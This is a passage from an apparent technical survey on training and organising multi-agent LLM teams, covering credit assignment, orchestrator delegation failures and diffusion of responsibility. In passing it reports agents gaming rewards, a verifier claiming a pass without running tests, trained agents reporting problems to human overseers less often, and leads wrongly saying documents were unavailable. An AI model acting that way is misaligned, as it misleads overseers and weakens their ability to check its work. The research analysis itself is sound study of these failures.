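Removing 1/T is the first of three changes that Zhang and colleagues make. The second is to reward steps for their influence. A single run shows only one continuation of each step, so an estimate of influence from one run depends heavily on wording. To reduce this dependence, Zhang and colleagues group steps from different runs that mean nearly the same thing and average the influence within each group. Anyone who copies the method should check the sign of the influence formula, because the printed version gives a negative number to a step that makes the next output more likely.

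The third change is a reward for restarting. As the reasoning agent contributes more, the conversations get longer and an early mistake has more chances to mislead it. The agent can now write a marker to discard its earlier replies and begin again. The training program then recalculates the probability of the final answer without those replies. If the answer is correct, the reward is +1 when the probability rises and −1 when it falls. If the answer is wrong, the signs are reversed. Models rarely restart unprompted, so the researchers first trained them on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart.

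The advantage of each step becomes

A_step = A + 0.1 · C + 0.1 · D

where C is the influence and D the restart reward, both rescaled to be comparable with A. The table gives accuracy in percent for the model with 7 billion parameters.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Full remedy | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
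| Full remedy with 1/T restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Full remedy without influence credit | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Full remedy without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

The AIME column means little because that test has 30 problems, so a score of 20.0 percent is six correct answers. On the larger OlympiadBench, removing influence credit lowers accuracy by seven points, and restoring the 1/T factor lowers it by more than four. Dropping the factor therefore evidently helps, even if the theorem does not fully explain why. The table shows accuracy, not how much each change reduced laziness. With the full remedy, both agents' influence grew during training.

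The full remedy also beat the single agent on average, scoring 58.4 percent against 55.1 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 62.5 against 58.1 with the 14-billion-parameter model. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, the teams have two members, and all the tasks are mathematics problems. Whether a large model with tools and files to inspect would also contribute little remains an open question.

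Influence is also an imperfect measure of contribution. A reasoning agent that confidently states a wrong number greatly changes the next output. In the billing repair, a verifier that ran every test and one that ran none may both report a pass, and the planner then does the same thing either way. Influence is therefore a better measure for agents that supply content than for agents that check it.

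Zhang and colleagues also tried a more obvious remedy, having a second model score every turn. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. But their formula adds the score to the ratio rₜ rather than to the advantage, which alone might have destabilised training.

### Other ways to assign credit, and what they cost

A direct way to find out what an agent contributed is to take it out:

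credit of agent m = R(full run) − R(run without agent m)

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this difference to discourage free-riding, since an agent whose removal changes nothing gets no credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, is more thorough because it averages what an agent adds to every possible subset of the others, but even the billing team's five agents form 32 subsets, counting the empty one. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore approximates it by masking one subagent at a time in a finished run. In one case, a subagent had looked up a historical percentage, 92, and got full credit because the planner guessed 85 without it.

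This credit nearly doubled the training time, from about 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. Accuracy on questions that need several look-ups rose from 47.0 to 50.8 percent, and the trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. Even so, only 13 percent of subagents improved the result after training, while 4.4 percent made it worse and the rest made no measurable difference.

Not all of those were idle. If both billing executors find the same fault, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero, whereas the true Shapley value would give each of them half. A diligent verifier gets zero whenever the draft was already right, which is 90 percent of the time in the example above. Masking can also miss real work when a later subagent's assignment already reflects what the masked one found, because part of that contribution stays in the run. *Counterfactual Credit Policy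 Optimization* therefore requires that the comparison run not depend on what the removed agent did.

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs much less computation. It calculates the average and standard deviation of rewards separately for each agent. Suppose a team attempts a question five times, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. Three attempts answer at once and succeed. The other two call a search agent, and one of them fails. The group's average is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so the search agent's two runs get advantages of 0.5 and −2. On balance, training then discourages what the search agent wrote, and the updates are large. If the search agent's own average and standard deviation (both 0.5) are used instead, the advantages are 1 and −1, which cancel out and are smaller in average size.

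In one experiment with three agents, each a separate 7-billion-parameter model, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned never to call its search agent. It scored an average of 28.0 percent on seven question-answering benchmarks, against 43.8 percent when training used a separate reward average for each agent. When the agents shared one model, separate averages improved the score by only about one point. The method adds almost no computation, but it does not address free-riding directly, because the billing verifier still gets the same reward for an empty check as for a real one whenever the repair succeeds.

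Comparing repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent contributed to the result or was merely present. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) tests this on agents that learn by revising written instructions while the models stay fixed. The researchers planted harmful instructions in some agents. An earlier method, which judged each run separately, rewarded a harmful instruction for successes it did not contribute to. Comparing runs agent by agent identified every planted instruction as harmful. This requires repeated runs, and eight attempts at each task take eight times the work of one.

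A language model can also read the whole transcript and judge how much each agent contributed, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes. This requires no masked runs, but agents could learn to write reports that raise the judge's rating without contributing more.

### When a shared reward is enough

Some teams of agents do well without any of this. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in groups of up to nine agents, giving every agent in a group the same advantage. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent, whereas the lazy-agent account would predict a fall. One likely reason is that the groups worked against a deadline, so an idle agent wasted time the group could have used.

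Much of the group's advantage came from extra computation, since a single agent given as many tokens as the group recovered about four fifths of it. The agents reported problems to human overseers less often in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though they did not test the explanation. If they are right, training that doesn't reward the billing team's note to the finance department could make the team less likely to send it.

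In one of Jha and colleagues' tasks, each agent holds a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete sorted list. The whole team fails if one agent stays silent, so no agent gains by contributing little. Rewarding agents for their own success worked badly here, because sending a number uses the sender's tokens and helps only the others. Individual rewards can therefore discourage agents from contributing. The models in this task had only 0.6 billion parameters, but the reasoning does not depend on model size. The billing verifier has a weaker incentive to contribute than these agents, since most repairs succeed without it.

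### What to measure during training

The first test should compare the team with a single agent trained on the same tasks with the same token budget. ReMA failed this test, and the failure was clear without measuring influence. The second test is to remove each agent in turn, at regular intervals during training, and score the remaining team on tasks not used in training. Rewards that encourage an orchestrator to delegate need separate checks.

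Removal tests take many runs when an agent matters only occasionally. If a verifier raises the success rate from 90 to 98 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference requires roughly 135 runs with the verifier and 135 without it. Planting faults is far quicker. A verifier that catches 80 percent of mistakes will almost certainly catch some of ten planted ones, while one that always answers "looks correct" will catch none.

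It also helps to log each role's number of turns, its blank or copied replies, and its influence on the next step, separately for successful and failed runs. In ReMA, these logs would have shown the reasoning agent contributing less while accuracy stayed flat. If the verifier starts to contribute less, the team can plant faults in the training tasks as well. At the token price above, checking is worthwhile once more than about 7.7 percent of drafts are wrong.

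## Checking whether the orchestrator really delegates

An orchestrator can learn to delegate badly in training even when its subagents work properly. It may do all the work itself (serial collapse). If the trainers respond by rewarding it for starting subagents, it may learn to start many that do nothing useful (spurious parallelism). In the billing repair, the planner might then write both code changes itself while ten subagents reread the customer's complaint.

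Serial collapse probably begins because delegating takes practice. An untrained orchestrator splits tasks badly and gets back partial or conflicting results, so its delegated attempts fail more often than its solo ones. Training then favours working alone, and the orchestrator stops getting the practice it needs. Kimi also says in its K2.5 announcement that feedback from independently running subagents is sparse, arrives late and keeps changing.

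### Rewarding delegation for a while

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a reward designed to prevent both failures:

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The term r_perf scores the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, which discourages serial collapse. The term r_finish rewards it when subagents complete the subtasks it gave them, which discourages spurious parallelism. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

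Zhang's survey describes r_parallel as a reward for real speed-up over working alone, but Moonshot's report calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for starting subagents. Under Moonshot's description, an orchestrator would still earn the reward for starting subagents that sit idle, even though they speed nothing up.

The next table uses invented figures to show what each term does. Suppose r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator starts subagents, r_finish is the share of subtasks completed, and each weight is 0.2 when in use. Suppose also that the orchestrator succeeds 80 percent of the time alone and, early in training, 65 percent when it delegates.

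| What the orchestrator does | Success only | With r_parallel | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delegates real parts, 90% of which get finished | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| Works alone and starts subagents that finish nothing | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Works alone and gives subagents trivial tasks | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

With r_parallel, even clumsy delegation earns more reward than working alone, so the orchestrator practises delegating. But starting idle subagents earns even more. Adding r_finish makes real delegation earn slightly more than starting idle subagents. However, r_finish does not stop an orchestrator from handing out trivial tasks, such as "reply with OK", which all get finished.

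Delegating trivial tasks earns a bonus until the weights reach zero, and by then the orchestrator must have learned to delegate well. Working alone earns 0.80, so delegation that succeeds 85 percent of the time is better even without the bonus. If delegation still succeeds only 65 percent of the time, training pushes the orchestrator back towards serial collapse. Keeping the weights up for longer gives it more time to learn to hand out trivial tasks. Removing the weights does not discourage that habit, because working alone earns the same with or without useless subagents, unless the reward also counts the resources they use.

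The timing therefore matters, but Moonshot has not published it. Its description of the reward gives no values for the weights. According to Zhang, the report also omits the schedule for reducing them, and gives too little detail about the optimiser, the training data and the effect of removing individual parts for anyone else to reproduce the method. Zhang found no principled way to set such a schedule in the literature the survey covers.

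The published results are encouraging. Accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel rose together during training. On broad web searches, *Kimi K2.5* reports that using subagents raised a combined measure of precision and completeness from 72.8 to 79.0 percent and cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5. Without runs that leave out one term at a time, nobody outside the company can say how much r_parallel or r_finish contributed to these results.

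### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

During this training only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training program treats their replies as outside information, like search results. Moonshot's reasons are that training all the agents together tends to be unstable and makes credit assignment difficult, since a correct final answer doesn't mean that every subagent did its part well. The team also saved computing time by starting with small subagents and switching to larger ones later.

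Freezing the subagents prevents them from learning to be lazy from the shared reward, as happened in the two-agent mathematics team, but it also prevents them from improving. If the billing verifier already tends to reply "looks correct" without running the tests, training won't correct that habit, and the orchestrator can only learn to give clearer instructions or rely on the verifier less.

### Counting the steps that someone has to wait for

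Moonshot also changed how it counts the length of a run. It divides the run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that work at the same time. The count is

critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t )

where S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i,t the number that subagent i takes. Only the longest-running subagent in each group counts, because the orchestrator has to wait for it.

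Suppose a task has three independent jobs of ten steps each. An orchestrator working alone needs 30 steps. If it hands all three to subagents at once, the count is 1 + 10 = 11, leaving out the work of combining the results. Starting seven more subagents that each take one step and do nothing useful raises the number of subagents from 3 to 10, but the count stays at 11. If the orchestrator splits the work unevenly among three subagents, into parts of 20, 5 and 5 steps, the count is 1 + 20 = 21, and the wait is almost twice as long as with the even split.

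Moonshot limits critical steps during training. With a limit of 15 in this example, only the even split finishes in time. Working alone then lowers r_perf itself, so the orchestrator still has a reason to delegate once the two bonuses are gone. Moonshot also wrote training tasks that are hard to finish alone within the limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files. The prompts do not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. These tasks teach it to delegate but probably give it little practice in recognising when delegation is unnecessary.

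Critical steps measure waiting time, not cost. The seven idle subagents raise the total from 31 steps to 38 without changing the number of critical steps, so a designer who pays by the token should also track total tokens.

### Answering directly and favouring one subagent

Small orchestrators can stop delegating simply because they cannot yet write a valid request. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to assign work to three larger models and several tools. When they started directly with reinforcement learning, most early attempts ended in badly formed or failed calls and received little reward. The model drifted towards answering in a single turn without tools.

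To fix this, they first trained the model on 4,470 examples of successful orchestration, favouring runs that had recovered from a failed call. The model then kept using its tools during reinforcement learning. If an orchestrator stops delegating early in training, designers should check what share of its calls fail before adding a bonus for delegation, because a bonus does little for a model that cannot make the call.

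An orchestrator can also delegate often but send nearly every call to one subagent. Before training, the small model sent most of its calls to GPT-OSS-20B and rarely used the other two models. After training, the three models received 34.2, 33.1 and 32.6 percent of the calls. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign of better load balancing, but an orchestrator that picked models at random would produce about the same split. The original preference wasn't obviously wrong, since GPT-OSS-20B had the highest average score of the three when each worked alone with tools.

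Restricting the trained orchestrator to one model lowered its average score from 70.5 to 65.5 percent, but this doesn't settle the question because that model was Qwen3-30B, not the model the orchestrator calls most often. A fairer test would send the same subtasks to the most-used model and to the alternatives and compare the answers. If the most-used model does best on all of them, sending it all the work is sensible.

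### Busy subagents and finished work

Released models show how little the number of subagents reveals. *SwarmBench* tests ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task and uses two measures. The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, over the time when at least one is running:

rate = Σₖ nₖ · Δtₖ / Σₖ Δtₖ

where nₖ is the number running during interval k and Δtₖ the length of that interval. The parallelism gain compares the time that all the model and tool calls would take one after another with the time the run actually took:

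gain = (T_model + T_tool) / T_wall

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained to delegate, had the highest rate. Its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain but only a moderate rate. Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten in average accuracy, although it was working in an unfamiliar harness with subagents from other companies.

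The gain can mislead too, because it counts useless calls as time saved. If every step in the three-job example takes a minute, the even split has a rate of 3 and a gain of 31 / 11, or about 2.8. Adding seven subagents that spend the full ten minutes repeating the others' work raises the rate to 10 and the gain to 101 / 11, or about 9.2, but nothing finishes sooner. A better measure divides the 30 minutes a single agent would need by the 11 minutes the run takes, which gives a speed-up of about 2.7 in both cases.

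*SwarmBench* cannot show complete serial collapse, because its rules forbid the orchestrator from using tools or answering on its own. A test for complete serial collapse would have to let the orchestrator choose between delegating the work and doing it itself.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) let three coding products, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, choose whether to delegate. They ran each product on 354 tasks, once with subagents available and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs. With subagents available, the products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens. They were also slower on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and test set.

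One run by Kimi Code shows how subagents can be busy without helping. The task was to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights text in log files. The orchestrator started 17 subagents to investigate how the original behaved and assigned none of them to write the replacement. It waited for all their reports before starting to write the program, and ran out of time while still planning. The result passed 0 of 785 tests. In another run, five subagents received documentation, utilities and other parts of a software package, but no agent received its core module, and the result also passed no tests.

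Li and colleagues call the tailspin pattern pseudo-concurrency because the work that decides the outcome still happens in sequence. It accounts for 47 of the 804 coordination failures they recorded. A more common failure, with 154 cases, was starting so much parallel work that too little time or money remained for the essential part. These cases resemble spurious parallelism, but they do not show that a reward for starting subagents caused them. The tailspin subagents did real investigation, and bad planning would explain the result equally well.

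Codex, by contrast, started subagents but never had two running at once in 24.3 percent of the runs where it had them available. Some of these runs may have saved time even though they look sequential, because the count leaves out Codex's main agent, which can keep working while a subagent runs.

An agent that can delegate may not do so. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao et al., 2026) describes a system in which a supervising agent reorganises a team whenever progress stalls. The task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Several versions of the team had failed at the same difficult component, and version 5 could have started a partner to help but never did. The supervisor then set up the parallel work itself, with one agent debugging the component and another improving the rest of the program on a separate copy. The program's speed rose from 0.34 to 0.49 times that of an expert-written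 one.

The second agent produced all of the improvement, since the debugger only established that its own approach would not work. Telling a single agent to leave the component alone might have worked as well. This is one episode in one run, so it is weak evidence that the team needed delegation. It does show that a designer who wants a second agent on a problem should have the harness start one instead of merely allowing it.

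### When working alone is the better choice

An orchestrator may be right to work alone. If it delegates, each subagent has to read material that the orchestrator has already read, and someone has to combine the results. Suppose there are N independent jobs of s steps each, and a subagent needs h steps to read the background. Working alone takes N · s steps. Delegating the jobs to N subagents in parallel takes 1 + h + s steps on the critical path, which determines the wait, and 1 + N · (h + s) steps in total. With three jobs of ten steps and five steps of reading, delegation cuts the wait from 30 steps to 16 but raises the total from 30 to 46. If the jobs take only two steps each, delegation raises both the wait, from 6 steps to 8, and the total, from 6 to 22.

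The billing repair is a borderline case. A planner that writes both changes itself uses 10,000 fewer tokens across the run than one that delegates them, as calculated earlier. The longest path is 20,000 tokens either way, because dividing the work and recombining it takes as much time as running two executors in parallel saves. If the code is equally good, the planner has good reason to work alone.

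*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested this on much larger tasks, in which agents built whole programs or libraries. One group of runs used a single agent. In the other, a sentence in the prompt allowed the agent to start subagents when useful. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. When both groups had spent the same amount, the single agent did as well or better.

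The benefit was larger on hard tasks, but much of it had little to do with working in parallel. On 16 hard tasks, subagents raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.8 points and the cost by 275 percent. A single agent often stopped as soon as its own narrow checks passed. A one-sentence instruction to study the original program's behaviour first and check against it before finishing raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by only 50 percent. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which works for longer before it stops, the benefit of subagents fell to 2.8 points and the instruction no longer helped.

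Li and colleagues' results also depend on task size. Claude Code solved 83 percent of short bug-fixing tasks alone and 59 percent with subagents available. On the longest tasks, it solved 2 of 28 alone and 6 of 28 with subagents. The successful cases suggest why delegation sometimes helps. In one, eight subagents prepared supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds. In another, a subagent found a mathematical condition that the main agent had missed, and the solution passed every check.

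Some evidence favours teams over a single agent. *SwarmBench* gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent as much money as a team led by the same model, and let it keep revising its answer until the money ran out. The team did better on three of four tasks. In writing long texts from many papers, for example, it scored 40.5 against the single agent's 31.3. The team's orchestrator could choose among six models for its subagents, so some of its advantage may come from having different models rather than from delegation. Delegation may still have helped, because searching sources and summarising documents are easier to divide than writing a program whose parts depend on one another.

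### Telling restraint from collapse

A single run cannot show whether the orchestrator should have delegated because, as Zhang points out, that depends on how a different run would have gone. A designer can instead run the same tasks in three ways: letting the orchestrator choose, making it work alone, and making it delegate. Suppose it chooses to work alone. If forced delegation doesn't improve the results enough to justify the extra resources, the orchestrator is showing restraint. If forced delegation is clearly better, the orchestrator has probably collapsed.

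Before concluding that an orchestrator tends not to delegate, the designer should check that it could. Codex, for instance, forbids subagents unless the prompt permits them. Without that permission, a run without subagents is not evidence of the model's habits.

The tasks should also vary in how easily they can be split into independent parts. A sensible orchestrator does one small job alone, starts a few subagents for three long, independent jobs, and starts more for ten. An orchestrator in serial collapse does all of them alone, while one with spurious parallelism starts many subagents even for the small job. Varying only the difficulty of the tasks is not enough, since a task may be hard because of one part that can't be split.

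In the work of Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 comes close to the sensible pattern of delegating where it helps. Across ten program-building tasks, it started between 4 and 13 subagents on four tasks and at most two on the other six. On three of those four tasks, the runs with subagents scored 12.6 to 18.6 points higher than the single agent, and on the fourth both scored above 99 percent. On the other six, the two set-ups scored within two points of each other.

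Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 were also allowed to delegate, but never did on two of the tasks where delegating helped Opus 5.5. This is reason to suspect collapse, but doesn't prove it. The researchers did not make those models delegate, so nobody knows whether it would have helped them too. The two models may also be less used to the harness, Anthropic's Claude Code.

Such comparisons need many runs. In the same study, two runs of one set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, which is more than the usual benefit of subagents. On 10 of 30 tasks, repeating the comparison changed which set-up scored higher. A designer who tries each set-up once on a few tasks could easily mistake random variation for collapse.

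To detect spurious parallelism, the designer can adapt the removal test from team training, withholding the subagents' reports in some runs to see whether the result gets worse or takes longer. The designer can also list the parts of the finished product and name the agent responsible for each. In the tailspin run, such a list would have shown before any investigation began that no subagent was writing the program.

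A team that trains its own orchestrator with a temporary bonus should repeat these tests after the bonus reaches zero. If the orchestrator then stops delegating even on tasks that divide well, it had learned only to collect the bonus. If it keeps starting subagents whose reports make no difference, a penalty on token use may remove the habit.

None of this applies to a required step such as verification, which the harness should start whatever the planner decides.

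## Finding the pressures that make deployed agents skip work

Many designers buy ready-made models and never train the agents as a team. These agents still skip work, often because of how the designer has organised it. For example, no agent may be responsible for the result, or one agent may be able to do less work by leaving more for another. The designer can change how the work is organised without retraining the models.

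Missing checks were a recognisable problem in earlier systems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds (the MAST scheme). Missing or incomplete verification made up 6.8 percent of the failures. The wider category, which also covers wrong verdicts and runs that stopped too early, made up 21.3 percent. These are shares of recorded failures, so they do not measure how often agents skip checks they should run. They also do not identify why a check was missing. The traces came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. According to *ToMAS* (2026), the public collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, but it still includes models as old as GPT-4o and CodeLlama.

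### When no agent is responsible for the whole

People are less likely to help a stranger when others are present, because each can assume that somebody else will help. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this also happens in teams of agents. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine running the same model. The team's project manager split the work into eight parts and assigned one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another.

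One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing sepsis cases and overspending. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Meeting the 95 percent target required treating at least 27 of the sepsis patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program treated nobody else. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

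With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second job was to write a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A designer therefore can't assume a model that works well in a team on one task will do so on another.

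The likely mechanism is that a coder writing one module may never run the finished program on patient records, so it never sees the program sending sick patients home. If it does see this, it may treat the fault as another coder's responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run tested the whole program, saw harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams generally did these things less often than single agents.

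They then calculated how much of the gap these three behaviours account for. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams across the five models. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they account for 84 percent of it. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12.4 to 10.4 points, a 16 percent reduction that was not statistically significant.

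The researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them, so neither percentage measures a cause. Most of the reduction on the sepsis task comes from adjusting for whether teams tried to fix the program. Adjusting only for testing and discovery still leaves a gap of 16.8 points. A program that a team tried to fix would probably score higher whatever the reason for trying, so the 84 percent is better evidence of where teams went wrong than of why. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

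The omission is not always a shortcut in the strict sense. If the project manager never assigned a test of the whole program, a coder that finished its module did what it was told, so the designer has to assign the test. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the safety score, compared with the original team. The last column gives the share of the gain on the sepsis task that the three behaviours account for.

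| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task | Share accounted for (sepsis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |

The safety lead, one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested and repaired the program much as single agents did. In teams with a safety document, the project manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and gave them to every coder. This did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the coders' decisions more cautious. The goals of catching sepsis and saving money conflict, so catching more cases this way also costs more.

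On the sepsis task, the group chat raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it by about 3 with Opus 4.6. It may have helped only some models because a chat lets agents report a problem without making any of them responsible for solving it. Mutual critique was also unreliable, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the project manager. Instructions to consider the safety of the whole system did not change this. This may be because each reviewer approved a single coder's work, so every module could pass while the program as a whole failed. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

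The remedies only partly worked on the news task. The lead alone made almost no difference, and the lead and document together closed about two thirds of the gap. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. The experiments used only Anthropic models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

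In the billing repair, the designer could make one executor responsible for correct bills and let it edit both halves of the code. The verifier should not have this role, because it would be checking its own changes. Before the executors start, the planner could also publish a rule that no customer pays for the days after a cancellation.

### Unpopular tasks and idle agents

Work can also go undone when agents choose their own tasks and some tasks earn less than others. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents a project with three steps. The agents spoke in turn for up to five rounds, and each could claim one step or pass. The project succeeded only if each step had exactly one agent at the end. In the prompts, the researchers gave the agents a reward-seeking personality but also asked them to consider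 the interest of the system.

Each step earned a reward and took time. The table gives the reward per unit of time for each of the three steps and shows whether the prompt included a warning that the system would fail if any step was left unassigned.

| Condition | Reward per unit of time | Warning | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.25, 2.00, 1.00 | No | 2 of 3 |
| C2 | 0.67, 1.00, 1.50 | No | 1 of 3 |
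| C3 | 1.25, 2.00, 1.00 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| C4 | 0.67, 1.00, 1.50 | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| C5 | 1.25, 2.00, 0.25 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| C6 | 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Yes | 3 of 3 |

With the warning, failures on the first two sets of steps fell from three in six runs to one in six. But when two steps had very poor rewards, every run failed despite the warning. Huang and colleagues report that agents delayed claiming these steps so that another agent might take them. An agent lost nothing by passing until the project failed, so waiting was a reasonable risk for each agent individually.

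Three runs per condition are too few to estimate a rate, and agents with a less greedy personality might behave better. But the designer can easily avoid the problem by assigning every step instead of asking for volunteers. If agents must choose, the reward for each step should reflect the effort it takes. In C5, the worst step was worth 1 point for 4 units of time and would have to be worth 5 points to match the next-best step.

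Agents may also leave their assigned role when waiting is penalized. In another of these experiments, a picker fetched items from warehouse shelves and a packer shipped them. Agents earned 10 points for each completed operation and lost 0.1 points for each second they were idle. The packer was faster, so it often had nothing to do. In one run where it stayed in its role, its score fell to −18.8, equivalent to the penalty for 188 seconds of waiting.

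With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer began doing the picker's job in 9 of 10 runs, in four of them from the start. With GPT-4o mini, it kept to its role in all 10. The researchers suggest that more capable models look harder for ways to earn reward, but a comparison of two models can't establish this. They also suggest, but did not test, that the role changes might disappear without the idling penalty. The prompt gave the agents role names but no other instruction to stay in their roles, and the software let either agent do either job.

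A packer that starts picking does extra work, so it isn't taking a shortcut, but taking over another agent's role can still remove a safeguard. If the billing verifier lost points while waiting for the executors, it might start rewriting the refund code itself, and the repair would have no independent check. The designer should not penalise a verifier for waiting or give it tools for editing the code.

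### Avoiding conflicts by avoiding collaboration

Agents assigned to collaborate can save effort by working separately. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for people to play on the web. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code.

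The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often produced conflicting changes and then abandoned them. The share of pull requests merged into the game fell steeply as the groups grew. With 80 agents, the two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents worked on one another's files relatively often and still got most of their changes accepted.

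Anthropic measured collaboration by how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Anyone monitoring only the number of accepted changes would have thought Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were good collaborators.

The instructions made little difference. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which kinds of team, such as core programming or play testing, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. In all three versions, the games ran at speeds unsuitable for people and had interfaces that were hard to understand. Since every model produced a poor game, the experiment can't show whether more shared code would have made a better one. Dividing a program into separately owned files is normal engineering practice, but it becomes a shortcut when the parts have to work together and no agent integrates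 them.

It makes sense for agents to work separately when the parts of a task don't depend on one another. Anthropic also had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 software projects, sharing their findings on a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that searched independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the 266 flaws were outside the areas where the independent agents had to look. Within those areas, both sets of agents found similar numbers of flaws per token.

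Agents may also avoid contacting another agent that has something they need. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations and held different documents. A lead agent could look up the others in a directory but often contacted none of them. Whether it contacted them depended mainly on whether it was told in the task that another agent held a missing document. One lead dismissed the others as "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". Other leads reported that documents had not been provided, although an agent they had never contacted had them.

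When the agents did talk, they accepted one another's claims. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents' claims were checked only when the system forced a comparison, for example with a program that compared two results. The analysis relied partly on automatic labelling and may have missed cases, and the researchers make no claim about how often each failure occurs. Even so, a designer can reasonably state in the task which agent holds which information, and have the harness compare important claims with their source.

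### When the cost falls on others

An agent can also slow everyone else down by saving itself effort. An example about two roads, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, can be adapted to show how this leaves a whole group worse off. Suppose many executors each have a change to test. Each can test its own change, which takes one hour, or send it to a shared test machine. The machine takes x hours, where x is the share of executors that use it.

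The machine never takes longer than an hour, so no executor has a reason to avoid it. If all of them use it, x is 1 and everyone waits an hour. The average wait is

W = x · x + (1 − x) · 1

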